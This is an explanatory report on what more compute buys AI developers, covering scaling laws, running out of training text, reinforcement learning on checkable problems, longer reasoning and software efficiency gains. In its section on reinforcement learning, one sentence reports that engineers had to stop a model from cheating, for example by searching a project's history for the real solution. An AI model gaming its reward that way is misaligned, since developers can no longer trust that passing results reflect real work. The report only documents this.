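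Utilisation figures don't capture such losses, because researchers abandon the losing methods before anyone trains a large model with them. This also makes the losses from the lottery hard to estimate, and some of the abandoned methods were probably just worse. The argument is a reason to doubt that transformers are the best possible use of silicon, but it does not show that a better method exists.

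New kinds of chip could give other methods a chance, but they too suit some workloads better than others. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia and AMD graphics chips with five alternatives. One of these, Groq's chip, keeps all its data in very fast on-chip memory, and was up to 300 times as fast as an Nvidia H100 on some small operations. But that memory is so small that a model such as Llama 3.1 70B has to be spread over hundreds of chips, and communication between them cancels much of the speed advantage.

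Software was another obstacle. A compiler has to translate a program into a chip's own instructions before the program can run, and Golden and colleagues found that this could take up to 5,000 times as long for the newer designs as for graphics chips. So a researcher who wants to try 20 variations of an unusual idea in an afternoon has a strong reason to use a graphics chip, even if the chip does not suit the idea.

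## What more training compute buys

With more chips, a developer can train a larger model, train it on more text, or do both. For a given training method, loss falls predictably enough as models and datasets grow that researchers can forecast the loss of a large run by fitting a scaling law to many small ones.

### The Chinchilla formula

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. This formula described the results:

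loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

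| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit (2022) | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Corrected fit (2024) | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP by the six-operation rule, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. With the original exponents, the best use of ten times the compute is to make the model about 2.9 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. This divides the model-size term by 2.9^0.339 and the text term by 3.5^0.285, both about 1.43. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, the part above E.

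To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about the same compute as Gopher, a model four times larger that DeepMind had built following the faulty 2020 rule. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The corrected values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. The original values fitted these runs badly. One of the lead researchers on the original work explained that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding in the published numbers made the fit worse. The original formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected formula recommends about 20, in line with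 the original team's other two methods.

With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss, but there is less reducible loss to begin with. Chinchilla's calculated loss is 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor, and ten times the compute would lower it to about 1.92. A model that had assigned the right next token a 50% probability would then assign it about 53%.

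A 70-fold increase in compute, like those between successive GPT models, roughly halves the reducible loss under either fit. Ord's million-fold increase was for halving the whole loss, which no amount of compute could do if the floor is real. Both descriptions are fair, and to choose between them we would need to know what a model learns to do as the last few hundredths of reducible loss disappear.

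The formula leaves out the cost of using the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many customers train smaller models on far more text, because each answer then costs less. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter. The formula also treats every token as new and equally useful, and it has no term for post-training.

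*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors also grow as the gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the run it has to predict. When Hoffmann's team compared model sizes at fixed compute budgets, the largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Grok 4 used roughly 170,000 times that.

### From loss to test scores

Hooker objected that scaling laws reliably predict only loss. Test scores do rise with compute, though less regularly than loss falls. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics test, they rise by about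 17 points, with much more scatter.

Those slopes probably overstate the effect of compute, because the models trained with the most compute also tend to be the newest and to benefit from better methods. One way to avoid this problem is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting all tests on a common scale. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the expected result rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. They chose the capability and difficulty scores that best reproduced 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

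In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the training compute added an average of 0.39 units of capability. This estimate comes from fitting a straight line within each family for capability against the logarithm of training compute. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the same scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so 0.39 units is about 70% of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so it is also roughly eight months of progress. The estimate is based on only 12 models, and the results for individual families range from 0.28 to 0.46.

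The same work relates capability to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. By that conversion, 0.39 units corresponds to tasks about four times as long. The conversion is loose because the models used to derive it also differed in post-training, but it suggests that a difference of a few hundredths in loss can matter a great deal.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a figure equivalent to about 15 points on the published ECI scale for each tenfold increase in training compute. They note that the relationship has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, though they want estimates that extend beyond 2024. If they are right, the latest tenfold increase raised capability about as much as earlier ones did. This is compatible with Ord's argument, which was about the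 resources each step requires.

### How much is compute and how much is method

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much of the difference between models' scores is explained by training compute. It uses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It splits the differences between models into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each developer's own methods, and whatever was peculiar to a single model.

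Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation among all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Developers' own methods explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the analysis included.

Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times more, while DeepSeek's advantage over them was only 2.3-fold. These estimates count distillation among a developer's methods, so part of an advantage like Microsoft's may come from compute that somebody else paid for. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

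Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the highest-scoring models' performance to compute. They conclude that a developer without access to more compute is likely to fall behind.

This conclusion is less certain than the rest because it compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed. In the analysis, the compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI has estimated 6.4 × 10^25, only 76 times as much as Llama 2. With that estimate, compute would account for about half as much of the improvement. The lower estimate would also be another possible explanation for the finding that GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually badly. The slope of 2.2 per tenfold increase in compute is more reliable because it is based on hundreds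 of models.

### The record of larger runs

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a test of what a larger pre-training run could do, and many people considered the result a failure. According to Transformer, Josh You believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-4.5 was a substantial improvement over GPT-4 by Ho's measure, scoring 0.49 units more. On the average Llama slope, a gain of that size would take about 18 times the compute with no change of method. Whether this is a good result depends on how much compute OpenAI used. Epoch AI estimates three times GPT-4's compute, though it labels the estimate low-precision. In that case, GPT-4.5 did much better than extra compute alone would explain. Other outsiders have guessed about 30 times GPT-4's compute. In that case, it did slightly worse than the slope predicts,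 even though OpenAI had had two years to improve its methods.

Competition contributed just as much to the disappointment with GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 2.16 to GPT-4.5's 2.09, so customers had little reason to pay for the much larger model.

xAI's experience was similar. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate it considers relatively precise, and Grok 4 used slightly more. On Ho's scale, Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3 at 2.51. It beat Claude Opus 4, which scored 2.26 and for which Epoch AI's speculative estimate is about a third of the compute, but it lost to GPT-5, whose pre-training was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". In 2025, then, better methods could outweigh a severalfold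 difference in compute.

Pre-training runs have probably grown again since then, but the evidence is thin. In late 2025, You did not expect a run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Other outsiders think the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, have already exceeded that. They base their estimates on the hardware a leading developer could have set aside. If 200,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their rating for 8-bit arithmetic, they would do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. At the 20% that Llama 4 Behemoth reached, they would do half as much.

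Even with an exact figure, it would be unclear how much the extra pre-training helped, because developers changed their post-training at the same time and have not published comparisons that separate the two effects.

### Running out of text

The Chinchilla formula calls for about three times as much text with every tenfold increase in compute, but people don't write fast enough to keep up. According to figures in Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), compute for pre-training has been growing about fourfold a year, while the text on the web has been growing about 3% a year.

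In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text there is, and they later updated their figures to 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

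They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training. But a developer can train on the good text more than once, which they thought could make it worth up to five times as much. The result is an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. They expected developers to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, which takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 100 times Grok 4's training compute and slightly above the level at which Epoch AI expected utilisation to start falling. But a developer that used DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter would use up the same text with 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about five times Grok 4's total.

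The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the larger of these runs would end with a loss only about 0.02 above the floor. The standard error on the floor is 0.03, so the formula cannot show whether a developer that ran out of text at that point would be missing very little or a great deal.

Other kinds of data can help. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to another 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, though nobody knows how well they can replace text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

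### What repetition costs

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much this hurts performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the last:

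effective text = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

Training on the same text four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is the equivalent of more than 16 times as much.

The formula is too optimistic about large numbers of repetitions, because it assumes that repetition can become useless but never harmful. In some of the paper's own runs, including one with 44 passes, loss began to rise partway through because the model was *overfitting*, which means memorising details of its training text rather than learning patterns that also apply to new text.

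*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with every extra pass and is larger for large models and small datasets. In a more detailed version, which fits better, each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

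Their formula changes how extra compute should be used. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best model under the original Chinchilla formula has 700 million parameters and is trained for ten passes over the data. Under Muennighoff's version, it has 950 million parameters and is trained for seven passes, and under Lovelace's, it has 2.2 billion and is trained for three. The team trained all three models and got losses of 3.02, 2.96 and 2.88, so the largest model, with the fewest passes, did best.

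Accidental repetition can be worse than deliberate repetition. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a tenth of the training tokens came from documents that appeared more than once. The damage was greatest when a moderately large set of documents was repeated many times. At the largest scale tested, a model could perform no better than one trained on clean data with two thirds of the compute.

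### Plentiful compute and a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get if its developer has unlimited compute but cannot get more text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens from the web, a tiny amount, so that they could use far more compute per token than anyone does in practice.

With the usual methods, extra compute soon became useless or harmful. Too many passes over the data raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss these methods reached was about 3.75.

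The most effective simple remedy was stronger *weight decay*, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. (Lovelace's team found that a tenfold increase in weight decay removed about 70% of the overfitting penalty.)

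Kim's team then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group of models is called an *ensemble*. The models differ in their random starting points and the order of their training text, so each learns somewhat different patterns. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As the number and size of the models increase, the estimated limit is 3.17. The usual method would need 5.2 times as much text to match that.

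The last figure comes from extending fitted curves to infinity. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token, but a single small model trained partly on text from an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the benefit.

Other methods give smaller gains but need less compute. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next token while random parts of the text were hidden from it. This improved the model about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text would have, and running the model took no extra compute.

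The gains may be useful sooner for specialised text, which is even scarcer. Kim's team took an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models used together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%.

For general pre-training, practical use is much further off. The largest dataset in Kim's main experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about 9,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3's. The fitted curves suggest that the gains would persist with more text. The best single model had seven parameters for every token of text, read the text eight times, and performed about as well as the usual method would with twice as much text. In the same proportions, a developer with DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would need a model with about 100 trillion parameters.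 Training it would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 150 times as much as Grok 4.

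## What compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning buys

Models can also learn from practice, which needs no new text from people. Since OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, developers have put fast-growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so users can also use more compute by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times.

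### How a model learns from checked answers

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, describes the training procedure in detail:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning each time. If none succeeds, or more than 80% do, the system drops the problem.
2. Otherwise the model continues until it has made 128 attempts.
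3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Sometimes another AI model does the marking.
4. The system subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation.
5. Training then makes every token of an above-average attempt more likely, and every token of a below-average attempt less likely.

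Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the system drops problems that are too easy or too hard.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the tokens it trains on, so training can use a lot of compute on few problems. Microsoft first limited each attempt to 8,000 tokens and raised the limit in stages to 128,000. At that limit, 128 attempts at one problem could take 16 million tokens.

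Checkable problems are scarcer than tokens. For programming, Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. About 4.87 million looked suitable, and only 265,617 of those became working exercises with reliable tests. The engineers also had to stop the model from cheating in ways such as searching a project's history for the real solution.

### Where the gains level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage of training. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. This formula fitted the results:

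pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows, and C is the compute used so far. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves around that point. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. B was about 2 for the best method, so the model would have 80% of its possible gain at twice M and 94% at four times M. At ten times M it would have 99%, and more training of the same kind would add almost nothing.

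Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, and others mainly helped the model approach it sooner:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A newer formula for turning scores into parameter changes | Higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling, slower start |
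| A larger model | Higher ceiling; it overtook the small model with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating new attempts while training continues | Faster progress |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling scores | Mostly faster or slower progress |

These effects depend on the rest of the method. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The precise arithmetic, which added nine percentage points in the original method, made little difference to the small model in the combined method but did help a larger model.

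The team then trained for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second. The experiment was large for public research but small by industry standards. Even at the chips' full rated speed, it would have used less than 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Some methods that did best in short runs fell behind in longer ones, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' warning about judging methods on small trials.

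The ceiling applies to one model, so it matters how much a better starting model raises it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and post-training. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

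Models with lower loss after pre-training solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pre-training and gains from reinforcement learning. The two stages therefore complement each other, and a developer with ten times the compute should use more for both.

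Most of Shen and colleagues' runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that a ceiling is easy to miss early in training. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to almost twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming levelled off.

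This makes companies' reports of steady progress hard to interpret. Microsoft's model improved along a roughly straight line for thousands of steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports similar progress, including on tasks outside the training set. Either company may have been well below a ceiling or about to reach one. (In two video games, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger, but they doubt that every task has such a law.)

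### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Reinforcement learning still accounted for a small share of training compute in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses this to explain why OpenAI's training runs shrank for one generation of models.

Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

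Further improvement was cheap too. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In the GPT-4.5 example, tripling post-training would add $4 million to the cost, while tripling pre-training would add $400 million.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, using a smaller model than GPT-4.5. It could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more practice problems and more experiments, and experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic was beating it at programming at the time.

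OpenAI had found a better use for its scarce chips than a bigger final training run. Its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI did not expect this kind of post-training to stay cheap. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, and any further increase would be as expensive as enlarging pre-training. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

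### Reasoning for longer

A language model that writes out the steps of a calculation can build on earlier results, detect a mistake and start again, which a model that answers at once cannot do. But writing ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as much arithmetic.

Ord compared the returns using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and its successor o3. The charts show results on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

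| What increased | By how much | Score on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning per question (o1) | 100-fold | About 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning (o1) | 100-fold | About 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning (o1 to o3) | 10,000-fold | About 26% to 88% |

In 2025, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved with longer reasoning at almost the same rate as o1. Scores for some other combinations of model and test levelled off below 80%. Models now have little room to improve on AIME, since Microsoft's model scored 97% on the 2025 competition.

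By these figures, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves performance about as much as reasoning three times as long. This was very good value while reinforcement learning was cheap. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training by about 9%, whereas reasoning three times as long would have tripled the cost of every answer.

As models improve, they also need less reasoning to reach a given result. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive.

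Developers can train models to reason more briefly, as Meta did by penalising long reasoning while training Muse Spark. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then used more again to solve harder ones. The point at which scores level off as reasoning gets longer therefore depends partly on the model, and a later model may score higher with the same compute or reach the same score with less.

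### Many attempts and one answer

Users can also run a model many times on the same problem. The attempts can run in parallel, so this need not take longer, but a person or a program has to pick out the right answer.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The table shows the chance that a user gets a right answer by picking at random from the attempts a checker accepts, assuming it accepts every right answer. Without a checker, the user picks at random from all the attempts.

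| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that also accepts 5% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 17% | 1% |

With a checker that mistakenly accepts 5% of wrong answers, accuracy levels off at 17%, because wrong answers are so common that the ones it accepts outnumber the right ones. After 100 attempts, a better checker improves accuracy far more than additional chips do.

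Taking the most common answer from many attempts doesn't require a checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make a wrong final answer more likely. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem when another model scores the attempts. With more attempts, a bad one is more likely to score very well by chance, so the final result can get worse.

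AI judges can also have trouble telling attempts apart. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined a judge's scores for 180 attempts at 36 computer tasks, each with both successes and failures. The judge gave 139 attempts a score between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the highest score was less than 0.02 above the next. Adding judges may not fix this, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns against assuming that their majority vote will converge on the truth.

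Even a perfect checker can't help with problems the model never solves. Cheng and colleagues tested a model with 14 billion parameters on BoxNet, where it succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved only 34% of them, so its successes were concentrated in a minority of the problems. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 attempts at each would have solved 98%.

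After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model solved 9.9% of BoxNet problems with one attempt and 51% with 1,024. But on mathematics tests, the training usually raised the success rate with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024. It made the model favour fewer approaches, an average of 2.7 per question instead of 3.2, and the model could lose a rare approach that a hard problem required. Shen and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning hardly changed what their larger chess models could solve in 16 attempts.

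In part, then, reinforcement learning trains a model to do on the first attempt what it could already do after many. This is still valuable because the checker is needed only during training, so customers who can't check answers benefit too.

### One bit per attempt

Ord objects that a model learns little from each attempt in this kind of training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) calculates how little, measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

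In pre-training, the model gets the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict most of that information, which leaves about 3 bits per token to learn. As a check, GPT-4's roughly 10^12 parameters can hold about 3 × 10^13 bits, and it trained on about 10^13 tokens, which also works out to about 3 bits per token.

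In reinforcement learning, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit:

- With 10,000 tokens per attempt, it gets 1/10,000 of a bit per token, or 30,000 times less than in pre-training.
- With a million tokens, as on a long programming task, it gets 3 million times less.

An attempt provides at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum when the model solves the problem half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is about 0.47 bits.

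The essay cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a scoring system that rewards partial success can provide more than one bit. It adds that some bits are much more useful than others. Whether a proof works is more useful to know than the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment, and many of the bits in pre-training come from such comments.

The calculation also doesn't explain why the returns diminish so quickly. If reinforcement learning always taught a model 30,000 times less per token, every improvement would take 30,000 times more compute, but each further improvement would multiply the compute needed by the same factor as in pre-training. That factor grows only if attempts become less informative per token as training goes on. This does happen to some extent, since Microsoft raised its limit on the length of attempts 16-fold, but it is unlikely to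 account for the whole difference.

Epoch AI adds that Khatri and colleagues' best method improved more than twice as steeply with added compute as a common earlier one, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. If OpenAI achieved the same improvement over its o1 method, the 10,000-fold increase in compute in Ord's comparison would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for longer reasoning. The evidence for very poor returns therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's early methods.

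A narrower version of the objection is more persuasive. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models much better at what they practise but doesn't bring the broad gains that pre-training did. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but one also got better at many other tasks while the other got worse at them.

### How much more compute software can use

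Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning let deep learning software use more compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the two amounts were about equal for Grok 4. Users can also get large gains on hard problems with checkable answers by using 100 times as much reasoning per question.

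The evidence is strongest in mathematics and programming, where developers can easily create many problems and check the answers. Larger models and better pre-training raise what reinforcement learning can achieve in these fields, so more chips should remain useful for some time. For work that takes an expert a week to judge, a lack of reliable feedback could limit developers long before a lack of chips does.

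## How fast better software reduces the compute needed

Most estimates suggest that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year. Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

The estimates are very uncertain, however. Including error bars, those that Anson Ho collected for Epoch AI's 2026 guide range from about a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction in compute a year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year would still take 9 × 10^25 next year. At the high end, it would take about 3 × 10^23, about as much as GPT-3 did.

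### Following one level of capability

The more direct way to measure software progress is to fix a level of capability and follow the compute of the cheapest model that reaches it. Suppose four models score at least 50% on some test:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cheapest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| B | January 2024 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| C | July 2024 | 5 × 10^24 | No |
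| D | January 2025 | 5 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model C doesn't count, because B had already reached the level with less compute. From A to D, the least compute needed to reach the level falls 16-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, A, B and D lie on a straight line whose slope gives the rate of progress.

With so few models, a single odd one can change the estimate a lot. If A's developer had been wasteful and used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the best-fitting line would show the compute needed falling almost 13-fold a year. Models released close together can distort the estimate even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate had lasted for a year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Ho treats such results as outliers and relies on the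 median of many lines.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts one of the first measurements of this kind. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They knew how much compute each classifier used because they trained it themselves, whereas people who study today's largest models usually have to estimate the compute from outside.

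Researchers can also hold compute fixed and compare how well models perform. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho compares this gap with how scores in the GPT series rise with compute, and estimates that better software cuts the compute needed 2- to 5-fold a year.

### Fitting a formula

The other way to measure software progress is to fit a statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many AI models at once. For their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the floor on loss, and let parameters and text become more useful over time:

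loss = A/(N × e^(a×t))^α + B/(D × e^(b×t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. If both effective quantities double every 17 months, a model released 17 months after the reference date performs as if it had twice the parameters and twice the text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text, so this is equivalent to four times the compute, and effective compute doubles every eight and a half months.

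Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and favoured the ones that best predicted models left out of the fit. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so it fell 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three.

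Ho and colleagues first estimated that the compute needed halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval), a 1.8- to 6.4-fold efficiency gain per year. The published version of their paper, which uses updated data, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range close to the earlier one, "roughly 2-6x per year", citing a 2024 study.

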